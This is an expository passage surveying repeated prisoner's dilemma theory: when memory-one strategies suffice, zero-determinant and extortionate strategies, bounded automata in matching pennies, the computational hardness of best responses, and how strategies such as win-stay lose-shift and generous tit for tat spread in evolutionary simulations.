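Suppose Bob plays tit for tat and Ann repeats the cycle C, C, C, D, which requires her to remember two rounds. The outcomes, with Ann's action first, are CD, CC, CC, DC, and both players average 2.75. Ann cooperates after half of the CC rounds and after every CD or DC. A memory-one player who flips a coin after CC and otherwise cooperates would also average 2.75 against Bob, and so would Bob. This player defects at irregular intervals, but still in a quarter of rounds on average.

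*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to games with discounting. It also shows that Ann can ignore some of the information that Bob ignores. If he notices only how many of the two players cooperated in the last round, she can do the same. In one example, Ann always cooperates after a round in which only Bob cooperated, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after a round in which only she did. Rounds in which only she cooperated are three times as common as rounds in which only he did, so she can cooperate with probability 7/16 after either kind of round without changing either player's payoff.

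This works if Bob can update what he remembers after each round without looking further back. He cannot do so if he remembers only a count of the other player's cooperative actions over two rounds. Levínský and colleagues had already found that the same condition is enough for best responses. Once Bob's strategy is fixed, Ann faces a one-person decision problem, with Bob's memory as part of her environment. She can therefore best respond with no more states than Bob has, even if his automaton chooses its actions at random.

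A player sometimes needs at least as much memory as her opponent to play a best response. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017) prove in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* that for every n, some memory-n strategy has no best response with memory shorter than n.

### What the theorem does not cover

Press and Dyson used their theorem to show that zero-determinant strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, work against opponents with any amount of memory. They concluded that the player with the shorter memory sets the rules of the game. But Ann's four frequencies describe how she plays against one strategy of Bob's. If Bob adapts to her over time, his next move no longer depends on the last round alone, and her replacement strategy may earn more or less than her original one.

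The theorem also does not cover a player who faces several different opponents. Suppose Ann meets two kinds of players and cannot tell them apart in advance. Indifferent players cooperate 90% of the time whatever she does. Responsive players cooperate 90% of the time after she cooperates, but only 10% of the time after she defects. Her best response to indifferent players is to always defect, which earns her an average of 4.6 per round. Her best response to responsive players is to always cooperate, which earns her 2.7.

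No memory-one strategy achieves both, because either kind of player may cooperate or defect after anything Ann does, so a single round is weak evidence about which kind she faces. With a longer memory, she could defect for twenty rounds, count how often the other player cooperated, and then settle on the better reply. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) finds that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform memory-one strategies against several opponents.

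In an evolving population, a strategy's success also depends on how well it does against copies of itself. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) notes that this payoff can depend on how much the strategy remembers. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) gives a reason: players with longer memory can recognise their own kind from a sequence of moves and treat them differently from everyone else.

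Finally, the game has to be endless. Chen and colleagues prove that in games of fixed length, some memory-one strategies have no best response with constant recall. Grim trigger is an example, because the best reply to it is to defect only in the last round.

### When a player's own moves are enough

If Bob is a reactive-n player, Ann can predict him from her own last n actions, without using his past moves. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that she can replace any strategy with a self-reactive-n strategy without changing either player's payoff, and that at least one best response is a deterministic strategy of this kind. We can therefore check whether a reactive-2 strategy is a best response to itself by comparing it with only 16 alternatives, or 256 for a reactive-3 strategy.

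The alternatives have to include strategies that depend on the player's own moves. LaPorte and colleagues give an example from the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Bob always cooperates after two cooperative actions by the other player, never after two defections, and 85% of the time after one of each. Two players with this strategy can cooperate in every round and earn 2 each per round, and no reactive-2 strategy earns more against it. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting gains 3 in 85% of rounds and loses 1 in half of all rounds, for an average of 2.05. A simulation limited to reactive-2 strategies could therefore make Bob's strategy look stable when it isn't.

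In some games Ann can remember even less than Bob and still have a best response to his strategy. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on Ann's action and one that depends only on Bob's. The donation game is additive, since cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, whatever the other player does. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove that in additive games Ann has a best response to any reactive-n strategy that uses only her own last n − 1 moves.

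The proof cuts long cycles into shorter ones. Suppose Bob is a reactive-3 player and Ann's best response is to repeat C, C, C, D. She has to recall three of her own moves, because she defects after C, C, C but cooperates after D, C, C, and the last two moves are the same in both cases. Cutting the cycle at this point gives two simpler plans, always cooperating and repeating C, C, D. In an additive game, the payoff from the original cycle is a quarter of the payoff from always cooperating plus three quarters of the payoff from repeating C, C, D. At least one of the simpler plans therefore has a payoff as high as the original's, and Ann can play either by recalling two moves. For more complicated cycles, the proof repeats the cut until recalling n − 1 moves is enough.

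Against a reactive-1 player, n − 1 is zero, so Ann needs no memory. Either always cooperating or always defecting is a best response. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) show in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* that this is because only the frequency of each action matters. If Ann cooperates in 70% of rounds, in whatever order, she gets 70% of the payoff from always cooperating plus 30% of the payoff from always defecting, which can't be more than the better of the two payoffs. The same argument covers games with more than two actions, such as a donation game in which players can also punish.

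With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the prisoner's dilemma is not additive, because T + S is 5 while R + P is 4. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability 0.7 after Ann cooperates and 0.2 after she defects. She averages 2.1 by always cooperating and 1.8 by always defecting. Alternating earns her more, an average of 2.2, but to do it she has to remember her own last move.

### Beating an unknown automaton

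In all of these results, Ann tailors her reply to a strategy that Bob has already fixed. In matching pennies, he has good reason to keep his strategy secret. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their choices of heads or tails match, and loses 1 if they differ. In a single round, the best average either can guarantee is 0, by flipping a coin. Suppose they play forever, Bob using an automaton with at most m states and Ann one with at most M. They can choose their automata at random before the game, but the automata do not randomise.

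If Ann knew Bob's automaton, she could track its state and win every round with only m states. She needs her other states to find out which automaton he is using. When m is 1, Bob plays either heads forever or tails forever, and two states are enough for Ann. She starts with heads and switches to tails if he plays tails.

Ben-Porath extends this to any m. Ann lists every automaton Bob could use, begins with a reply that beats the first, and then considers the others in turn. If an automaton makes the same moves against her as an earlier one, her existing reply beats it too. Otherwise, its moves in some round distinguish it from the earlier ones, and at that point she adds a branch with m new states that beat it from then on. Whatever Bob uses, the finished automaton wins every round from some point on, and it has at most m states for each automaton on the list.

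Neyman describes a method that needs far fewer states but relies on luck. Ann's automaton contains many blocks of m states, each with a random guess at Bob's next m moves. She wins as long as the guess is right, and goes to another block when it is wrong. If she gets through a whole block, Bob's automaton must have returned to a state it was in earlier in the block. She then jumps back to a point in the block that she chose at random before the game. If that point is where Bob's automaton was last in that state, both players repeat the same moves forever, and Ann always wins.

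Each block succeeds with probability at least 1/(m2ᵐ), so 5m2ᵐ blocks give Ann about a 99% chance of at least one success. The table shows how many states are enough for each method.

| Bob's states | Complete list | Guessing, with a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,496 | 360 |
| 10 | About 10²⁴ | 512,000 |
| 20 | About 2 × 10⁵⁹ | About 2 billion |

Neyman proves that if M is at least e^(Km) for a constant K above ln 2 (about 0.69), Ann's average payoff approaches 1 as m grows, so she wins almost every round when m is large. To meet this condition, her limit has to slightly more than double each time Bob gets another state.

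### When the advantage vanishes

Bob's best defence is to flip a coin m times before the game and repeat the resulting sequence forever, which takes m states. Ann sees the sequence repeatedly, but she can remember only what her current state records. If she has a million states, that is about 20 bits, whereas Bob's sequence contains 1,000 bits if he has a thousand states.

Ben-Porath's theorem gives an exact condition. If ln M becomes negligible compared with m as m grows, Ann's average payoff approaches 0, the value of a single round. Her advantage therefore disappears as m grows, even if M is the hundredth power of m.

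Suppose Ann begins one repetition of Bob's thousand flips in a particular state. Her moves depend only on that state and on the flips she has seen since, so each has an even chance of being right. The probability that she wins at least 60% of the thousand rounds is at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. Since she has watched earlier repetitions, she may begin in whichever of her million states does best against Bob's sequence. But the probability that any of them wins that often is at most a million times higher, or 0.2%. Because the probability for each state shrinks exponentially with m, the number of states Ann needs grows exponentially with m.

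This leaves a gap between the sizes at which Ann gains nothing and those at which she wins almost everything. Neyman conjectures that her payoff rises continuously in between, except perhaps for a jump at one critical size. He also proves that Bob doesn't need to randomise if his automaton is sufficiently larger than Ann's. When M ln M is small compared with m, some fixed sequence of m moves keeps Ann's payoff close to 0 even if she knows the sequence in advance.

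Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result for recall in 1988. As Ben-Porath reports it, a player with longer recall has no advantage in the limit if the logarithm of that recall length is negligible compared with the other player's recall length. This is because a player with short recall can produce very long cycles. For example, a player can repeat the random list of a million moves by recalling about forty rounds. An opponent who doesn't know the list would have to look back about a million rounds to see which move came next the last time through.

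### Punishment levels and secret coordination

Punishment is also a pure conflict, because one player tries to keep down a payoff that the other tries to raise. These theorems therefore determine the punishment levels in other games between two automata. If neither player has exponentially more states than the other, each player's punishment level is close to that of a single round in which players can randomise. If Ann has exponentially more states than Bob, she can push him down to what he would get if she always saw his action before choosing her own. In matching pennies, this lowers his punishment level from 0 to −1 and raises hers from 0 to 1. In games where the players can also gain from agreement, her advantage in states allows agreements that treat Bob worse and rules out some that treat Ann badly.

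In the prisoner's dilemma, this makes no difference, because Bob needs only one state to defect in every round and guarantee himself 1.

With three players, two may be able to coordinate in secret. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, use a version of matching pennies in which Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. Carol loses 1 if all three coins match and nothing otherwise. If Ann and Bob flip their coins independently, Carol loses 1/4 per round on average whatever she does. If their coins always matched each other but she could not predict them, she would lose 1/2 on average.

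When everyone has unlimited recall, Ann and Bob cannot secretly coordinate against Carol, because they have no private way to communicate and she has seen anything they might use to coordinate. Limited recall makes this possible because Carol forgets. If Ann and Bob each recall k rounds, they can come close to repeating a sequence of 2k random moves on which their coins match. If Carol recalls fewer than 2k rounds, she no longer knows what they played at the same point in the last repetition, so each pair of coins looks to her like a new random draw. Ann and Bob can therefore coordinate against someone who remembers more than either of them.

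Carol can respond by using her recent choices of heads and tails as notes on what the others did in rounds she no longer recalls. But writing these notes may lower her payoff, and Ann and Bob can read them. Bavly and Peretz report an earlier theorem by Peretz showing that Ann and Bob can hold Carol close to −1/2 despite her notes. For any fixed multiple, such as ten or a hundred, they can do this even if her recall is that many times as long as theirs, provided that Ann has enough duplicates of one of her actions.

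Bavly and Peretz prove that this advantage has a limit. They measure coordination in bits of mutual information, which is 0 when the two coins are independent and 1 when they always match. If Carol recalls m rounds, the average coordination per round is at most proportional to k/m, and her loss beyond the usual 1/4 is at most proportional to the square root of k/m. Their formula bounds this extra loss at about 0.1 once her recall is about 830 times theirs and all three recall lengths are large. If her recall is exponentially longer, she can predict both of them and lose almost nothing.

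### How hard it is to find a best response

Even when a best response needs no more memory than Bob has, Ann still has to find it. This is easy if she has his memory-n strategy as a table with one entry for each record of the last n rounds. Chen and colleagues draw each record as a point and each possible next round as an arrow between points. In an endless game, Ann can then move to the cycle of arrows with the highest average payoff and keep repeating it. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the table.

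A computer program can be much shorter than such a table, which makes the problem harder. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* considers programs that must choose each move within a time limit that grows as a power of the length of the history. Deciding whether Ann can reach a given payoff against such a program is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, Bob's program could treat Ann's first hundred moves as answers to a logic puzzle and cooperate afterwards only if they solve it. The program can check her answers quickly, but no known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

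If the limit is on storage instead of time, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists think is harder still. A best response can also need more storage than Bob's program does. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed multiple of the program's size is always enough, even with extra storage for tracking the round number.

This is compatible with the result that a best response to an automaton needs no more states than the automaton has. A program with N bits of storage can have 2ᴺ states. A best response may use the same number of states, but there may be no small program that works out what to do in each. Chen and colleagues cite proofs from the 1990s that in some endless games, a program can play a strategy to which no program can play a best response, even with unlimited time and storage.

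When both players have limited computers, a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium only because neither player can run a better reply. Unlike longer recall, more time or storage for both players can therefore destroy equilibria as well as create them.

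## Memory-one strategies and which of them last

For any longer-memory strategy played against a fixed memory-one strategy, some memory-one strategy would produce the same average payoffs. Theorists can therefore find out how a memory-one strategy does in single matches by pairing it only with other memory-one strategies. Each consists of only four numbers, so they can calculate the payoffs exactly and run simulations to see which strategies last.

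### Four probabilities

The four numbers are the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | g | 1 | g |

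A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability g.

### From probabilities to payoffs

Suppose Ann plays tit for tat and Bob plays (3/4, 1, 1/2, 1/2). Bob cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, always cooperates after a round in which only he did, and cooperates with probability 1/2 after any round in which he defected. The outcome of one round determines the probabilities for the next, so the game is a Markov chain with four states. In the table, Ann's move comes first. A CD round for Ann is a DC round for Bob, so after CD he uses his third number.

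| Last round | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the long run, each outcome occurs as often as the chain leads to it:

- CC follows three quarters of CC rounds and every DC round. DC rounds must therefore be a quarter as common as CC rounds.
- CD follows only a quarter of CC rounds, so it is also a quarter as common as CC.
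- DD follows half of CD rounds and half of DD rounds, so DD is as common as CD.

The four outcomes occur in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1 : 1. Ann's average payoff is (4 × 3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/7 = 18/7, or about 2.57. Each of Ann's defections copies one of Bob's, so rounds in which only she defects are as common as rounds in which only he does, and his average payoff is the same as hers.

This method gives a single answer only if the chain settles into the same pattern however play begins. It gives no single answer for two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate forever if both start by cooperating, take turns defecting if only one starts by cooperating, and defect forever if both start by defecting.

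### What one mistake does

Suppose that in each round, each player has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what they intended. A probability of 1 becomes 1 − ε and a probability of 0 becomes ε. Any outcome can then follow any other, so the opening moves no longer affect the long-run average.

The next table shows what happens if Ann defects by mistake in round 2 and nobody makes another mistake.

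| Round | Two tit-for-tat players | Two win-stay lose-shift players | Chance that two generous players (g = 1/3) are cooperating again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | CC | |
| 2 | DC | DC | |
| 3 | CD | DD | 33% |
| 4 | DC | CC | 56% |
| 5 | CD | CC | 70% |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until one of them makes another mistake, which is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. Over a long game, the four outcomes become equally common. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2.25 here. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because the mistakes that restore cooperation also become rarer.

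With win-stay lose-shift, Ann earns 5 from her mistake and defects again, while Bob earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. Generous players take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do, but they skip each retaliation with probability 1/3, so a mistake leads to two rounds of retaliation on average.

Generous tit for tat with g = 1/3 takes longer to correct a mistake than win-stay lose-shift, which Imhof and colleagues describe as the more efficient of the two at correcting mistakes, but it loses fewer points when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A one-sided defection gives the pair 5 points instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation, whereas mutual defection gives them 2. Two generous players therefore lose a combined 3 points on average after a mistake, and two win-stay lose-shift players lose 5.

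*Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* lists how each of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies plays against itself when errors are rare. Only three keep up full cooperation: always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection. A player using always cooperate or (1, 1, 1, 0) keeps cooperating with someone who always defects, so neither strategy is stable.

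### How much forgiveness is safe

A higher g ends retaliation sooner but makes defection more profitable. Suppose Ann plays generous tit for tat. She responds only to Bob's last move, so Bob can find a best response among plans that depend only on his own last move. This leaves three to compare:

- If he always cooperates, he earns 3.
- If he always defects, Ann cooperates with probability g, and he averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g. This is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/2.
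- If he alternates, he earns 5 whenever he defects, because Ann has just seen him cooperate. When he cooperates, she has just seen him defect, so he earns 3g on average. His overall average is (5 + 3g)/2, which is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/3.

Ann can therefore forgive at most one defection in three. In general, the limit on g is the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which comes from alternation, and (R − P)/(T − P), which comes from constant defection. In the donation game both equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

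### Why win-stay lose-shift is a borderline case

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no mistakes, a player who always defects against win-stay lose-shift averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. Errors give the defector an advantage. By Imhof and colleagues' formulas, at an error rate of ε, two win-stay lose-shift players average 3 − 5ε each, while a defector averages 3 − 1.5ε against one of them. If ε is 0.001, that is 2.995 compared with 2.9985. Against a defector, another defector averages 1 and win-stay lose-shift averages 0.5. Always defect therefore does better than win-stay lose-shift whatever the mix of the two in a population.

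A slight change to the strategy reverses this. If players cooperate after mutual defection with probability 0.9 instead of 1, a defector averages only 2.89, while two players who use the modified strategy still resume cooperation soon after a mistake. In the donation game, the original strategy is stable if b is more than 2c and errors are rare enough.

Win-stay lose-shift also depends on players moving at the same time. If Ann and Bob move alternately and Ann defects by mistake, their moves repeat the pattern D, D, C, and cooperation does not return without another mistake. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that in alternating games with errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy requires players to randomise after mutual defection.

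### Forcing a relation between the payoffs

The zero-determinant strategies of Press and Dyson force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. The name comes from a determinant that equals zero in their proof. A simpler argument leads to the same result:

1. Count Ann's action as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. The change from that number to her probability of cooperating next is p₁ − 1 after CC, p₂ − 1 after CD, p₃ after DC and p₄ after DD.
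2. Over a long game these changes average zero, because Ann's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever.
3. Suppose Ann chooses her probabilities so that the change after every outcome is the same linear combination of both players' payoffs in that round.
4. The average of this combination must then also be zero. Bob affects how often each outcome occurs, but he cannot change the equation.

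For example, Ann can hold Bob's average payoff at 2 by playing (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The changes are −0.1, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each is a tenth of the difference between 2 and what Bob just earned, so his payoff must average 2. Press and Dyson show that Ann can fix Bob's average anywhere from 1 to 3. She cannot fix her own average in this way, because the only strategy that satisfies the equations is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its opening move forever.

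An extortionate strategy instead fixes how the players divide their surplus, meaning whatever they earn above the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. Press and Dyson's example is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

| Last round | Change in Ann's cooperation | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Ann's surplus minus three times Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | −4/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| CD | −13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
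| DC | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each change equals the entry in the last column divided by 26. The changes average zero, so the last column does too, which means Ann's average surplus is three times Bob's.

If Bob always cooperates, only CC and DC can occur. Ann moves from CC to DC with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so there are on average seven CC rounds for every four DC rounds. She averages 41/11, or 3.73, and Bob averages 21/11, or 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11, a ratio of three to one. If Bob flips a coin every round, Ann averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52, and their surpluses have the same ratio.

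Anything Bob does to raise his own payoff raises Ann's by three times as much, and he earns the most by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who kept making small changes that improved his payoff while Ann demanded five times his surplus. In every run, Ann ended up with her maximum of 3.94 and Bob with 1.59, but they did not prove that this always happens. If Ann demanded a larger multiple, she could approach 4.33, but Bob's best payoff would fall towards 1 and he would have almost no reason to cooperate. Tit for tat is the zero-determinant strategy with a ratio of one, which is why Ann and Bob earned the same in the earlier example.

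Generous zero-determinant strategies instead fix the ratio between the two players' shortfalls from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. If Ann plays (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), her average falls short of 3 by twice as much as Bob's does. If Bob always defects, she averages 0.78 and he averages 1.89. Her average never exceeds her opponent's, but two players who use this strategy can cooperate in every round.

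### How strategies spread

To see which strategies last, theorists simulate a population in which players copy one another. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a population of N players who each play everyone else. At each step, two random players compare average payoffs. A player with payoff x copies the strategy of one with payoff y with probability

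1/(1 + e^(σ(x − y))).

The number σ is the strength of selection. If σ is 0, players ignore payoffs and copy with probability 50%. If σ is 1, they have a 73% chance of copying someone who earns one point more than they do, and a 27% chance of copying someone who earns one point less. A worse strategy can therefore spread by chance, especially if the population is small or selection is weak.

Occasionally a player adopts a new strategy, which is called a mutation. Many models assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. A new strategy that makes no difference to payoffs takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours a new strategy if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N, and Stewart and Plotkin call an established strategy robust if selection favours no new strategy against it.

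The assumption of rare mutations is convenient but doubtful for people. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) cites experiments in which people tried new strategies far too often for the assumption to hold. It also finds that frequent mutation keeps many strategies in the population at once and helps cooperation.

### Tit for tat prepares the way

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran the best-known simulations of memory-one play, and Sigmund describes the results in *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation* (1998). In their 1992 simulations, players responded only to the other player's last move and sometimes made mistakes. Generous tit for tat eventually sustained cooperation, but it could not spread among defectors. Tit for tat had to replace the defectors first, and the more forgiving strategy then replaced tit for tat.

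In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund let players respond to their own last move as well. Tit for tat again came first, but long runs usually ended in cooperation based on win-stay lose-shift, provided P + T was less than 2R. They explain that win-stay lose-shift players can correct mistakes and that they exploit unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise become common enough to attract defectors. Sigmund stresses that chance events early in a run could greatly affect what happened later.

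Imhof and colleagues used the donation game to calculate what happens in a large population that starts with only a few strategies and has rare mutations and errors.

| Available strategies | Which one takes over |
|---|---|
| Always defect, tit for tat | Tit for tat |
| Always defect, tit for tat, always cooperate | Always defect |
| Always defect, win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift if b is more than 3c and selection is weak |
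| All four | Win-stay lose-shift if b is more than 2c |

At the limit of b = 3c, win-stay lose-shift and always defect earn the same in an evenly mixed population. Win-stay lose-shift players average b − c with each other and −c/2 against defectors. Defectors average b/2 against win-stay lose-shift players and 0 with each other. Players meet both kinds equally often, so win-stay lose-shift earns more when the sum of its two payoffs, b − 3c/2, is greater than the defectors' sum, b/2. This happens when b is greater than 3c. With strong selection, the limit is about 3.6c.

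Tit for tat lowers the limit to 2c, even though it never takes over itself, because it quickly displaces defectors. Win-stay lose-shift then only has to resist defectors once it is established. Near this limit, generous tit for tat can do better than tit for tat or win-stay lose-shift. When Imhof and colleagues added a version with g = 1/3 and set b to exactly 2c, it made up 49% of the long-run population, always defect 46% and win-stay lose-shift 5%. At b = 2.5c, win-stay lose-shift rose to 93%.

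With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, P + T equals 2R, so Nowak and Sigmund's condition just fails. In *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games*, Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues (2020) nevertheless found that cooperation evolved in this game. They ran 80 simulations of a billion generations each, with an error rate of at least 0.001. Over time, win-stay lose-shift strategies made up 62.9% of the population, generous tit for tat 36.5% and always defect only 0.1%. They counted a strategy as win-stay lose-shift if it cooperated after mutual defection at least two thirds of the time, so the category includes the modified versions that resist constant defection.

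*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that the cooperation probabilities that evolve also depend on how much players give up by cooperating. When they give up little, they usually cooperate after both made the same move and defect after they made different moves, as in win-stay lose-shift. When they give up a lot, they tend to keep defecting after mutual defection.

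### Why extortion wins matches but not populations

Suppose a population contains only extortioners, who play (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and generous players, who play (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Nobody makes mistakes, and the generous players start by cooperating. Their average payoffs follow from the two linear equations.

| | Against a generous player | Against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 3 | 1.4 |
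| Extortioner | 2.2 | 1 |

An extortioner beats a generous player by 2.2 to 1.4. But against the same opponent, whether generous or extortionate, a generous player would earn more than an extortioner would. Two extortioners cannot each earn three times the other's surplus, so neither earns any.

In a population of two, only the result of their match matters, so extortion spreads. In a larger population, players also meet others who use their own strategy. With five or more players, generous players earn more on average than extortioners, whatever the mix of the two. If there are 100 players and σ is 1, a single generous player takes over a population of extortioners about 33% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. A single extortioner has almost no chance of taking over a generous population.

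Stewart and Plotkin found the same direction of change in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 100 players. They started a thousand populations at different extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant strategies to evolve. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations of more than a few players spent over 100 times as long near robust generous zero-determinant strategies as they would have by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were common and generous players were almost absent.

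Too much generosity is also a weakness. Stewart and Plotkin prove that under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its players' shortfall from R is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1) times their opponents' shortfall. This limit is about 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows. They also find that win-stay lose-shift is not robust, although populations still spend a lot of time near it. Generous players did particularly well against win-stay lose-shift when mutations were fairly common. Which strategy did best depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available.

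Extortion can still help cooperation get started. An extortioner earns 1 against a defector, the same as defectors earn from each other, so extortion can spread among them by chance. A win-stay lose-shift player earns only 0.5 against defectors, less than they earn from each other, but it earns 1.45 against extortioners, who earn only 1 from each other. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* similarly finds that in large populations, extortion is a temporary step between selfish strategies and more cooperative ones.

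The strategy that wins the most matches in a tournament may not score the most points. *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023) describes how Stewart and Plotkin reran Axelrod's early tournament with zero-determinant strategies added. Extortionate strategies won the most matches, but a cooperative zero-determinant strategy had a higher total payoff than both them and tit for tat.

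People do not always give in to extortion as Press and Dyson's Bob did. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired participants with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every human they faced, but they earned less than the generous opponents did. Participants refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own payoffs but lowered the extortioners' payoffs even more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result in longer games where participants knew that they were playing a computer. In those games, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. People may be less willing to give up earnings to punish a program, and longer games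 also give them time to learn that cooperating raises their own payoffs.

An extortioner who can adapt may have to stop extorting. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner earns the most by offering an equal split. Whether extortion succeeds therefore depends on which player can commit to a strategy and which one adjusts.

Stewart and Plotkin's robustness result also covers newcomers with longer memories, because no pair can average more than R each. But it assumes weak selection and no errors. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014) tested a strategy whose players spend ten rounds estimating an opponent's four probabilities and checking whether the opponent is doing the same. They then cooperate with their own kind and choose the best reply to anyone else. In simulations with errors, these players took over a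 population using a robust generous strategy about 16 times as often as a neutral newcomer would, and a win-stay lose-shift population about twice as often. Errors helped them by disrupting cooperation among the generous players more than among players who had already recognised each other.

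## Whether longer memory pays in evolution and in tournaments

A player gains nothing from a longer memory against a memory-one opponent whose strategy is fixed. A longer memory could help in a population or a tournament, where players meet many different strategies, including copies of their own. Simulations and tournaments suggest that it often does, although a player who uses a long memory badly can do worse than one with a good memory-one strategy.

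### How much a partner can forgive

Full cooperation has to be a best response to a partner strategy, which limits how often a partner can forgive. In the donation game, a reactive-1 partner can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. Glynatsi and colleagues work out the limits for players who look further back. With two rounds of recall, a partner has to meet three conditions:

- After two cooperative actions by the other player, they always cooperate.
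- After one cooperative action and one defection, they cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders.
- After two defections, they cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b.

The last condition ensures that an opponent gains nothing by always defecting. The middle one comes from an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Suppose Ann remembers two rounds and Bob alternates. In every two rounds, Ann responds once to the record CD and once to DC, while Bob loses c once. He therefore earns b times the sum of her two cooperation probabilities, minus c. Full cooperation would earn him 2(b − c) over the same two rounds, so alternating is no better if the two probabilities average at most 1 − c/(2b).

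Tit for two tats fails this test. Bob never defects twice in a row, so Ann never retaliates. He receives b in every round and pays c in every second round, for an average of b − c/2 instead of b − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 2.5 instead of 2. To be a partner, Ann would have to cooperate at most five times out of six, on average, after one defection in the last two rounds. (The strategy in LaPorte and colleagues' example, which cooperated 85% of the time in these cases, was just over the limit.)

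With three rounds of recall, there are five alternatives to check: always defecting, alternating, and repeating CCD, CDD or CCDD. The conditions are simpler for counting strategies, which depend only on how often the other player cooperated. If the other player defected in k of the last n rounds, a partner can cooperate with probability at most 1 − kc/(nb), so each remembered defection lowers the limit by c/(nb). For b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 1 − k/(3n).

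| Defections remembered | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 8/9 |
| 2 | | 2/3 | 7/9 |
| 3 | | | 2/3 |

A short calculation explains the formula. A defection saves Bob c and stays in Ann's memory for n rounds. In each of those rounds, it lowers her probability of cooperating by c/(nb), which reduces his payoff by c/n on average. Over n rounds he loses c, exactly what he saved. Longer memory therefore spreads the same amount of retaliation over more rounds, without letting a partner be more forgiving overall.

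The conditions hold even if the opponent has a much longer memory. They are also fairly robust to mistakes, because when mistakes are very rare, the most anyone can gain by deviating from almost any of these strategies is close to zero.

### Whether longer memory evolves more cooperation

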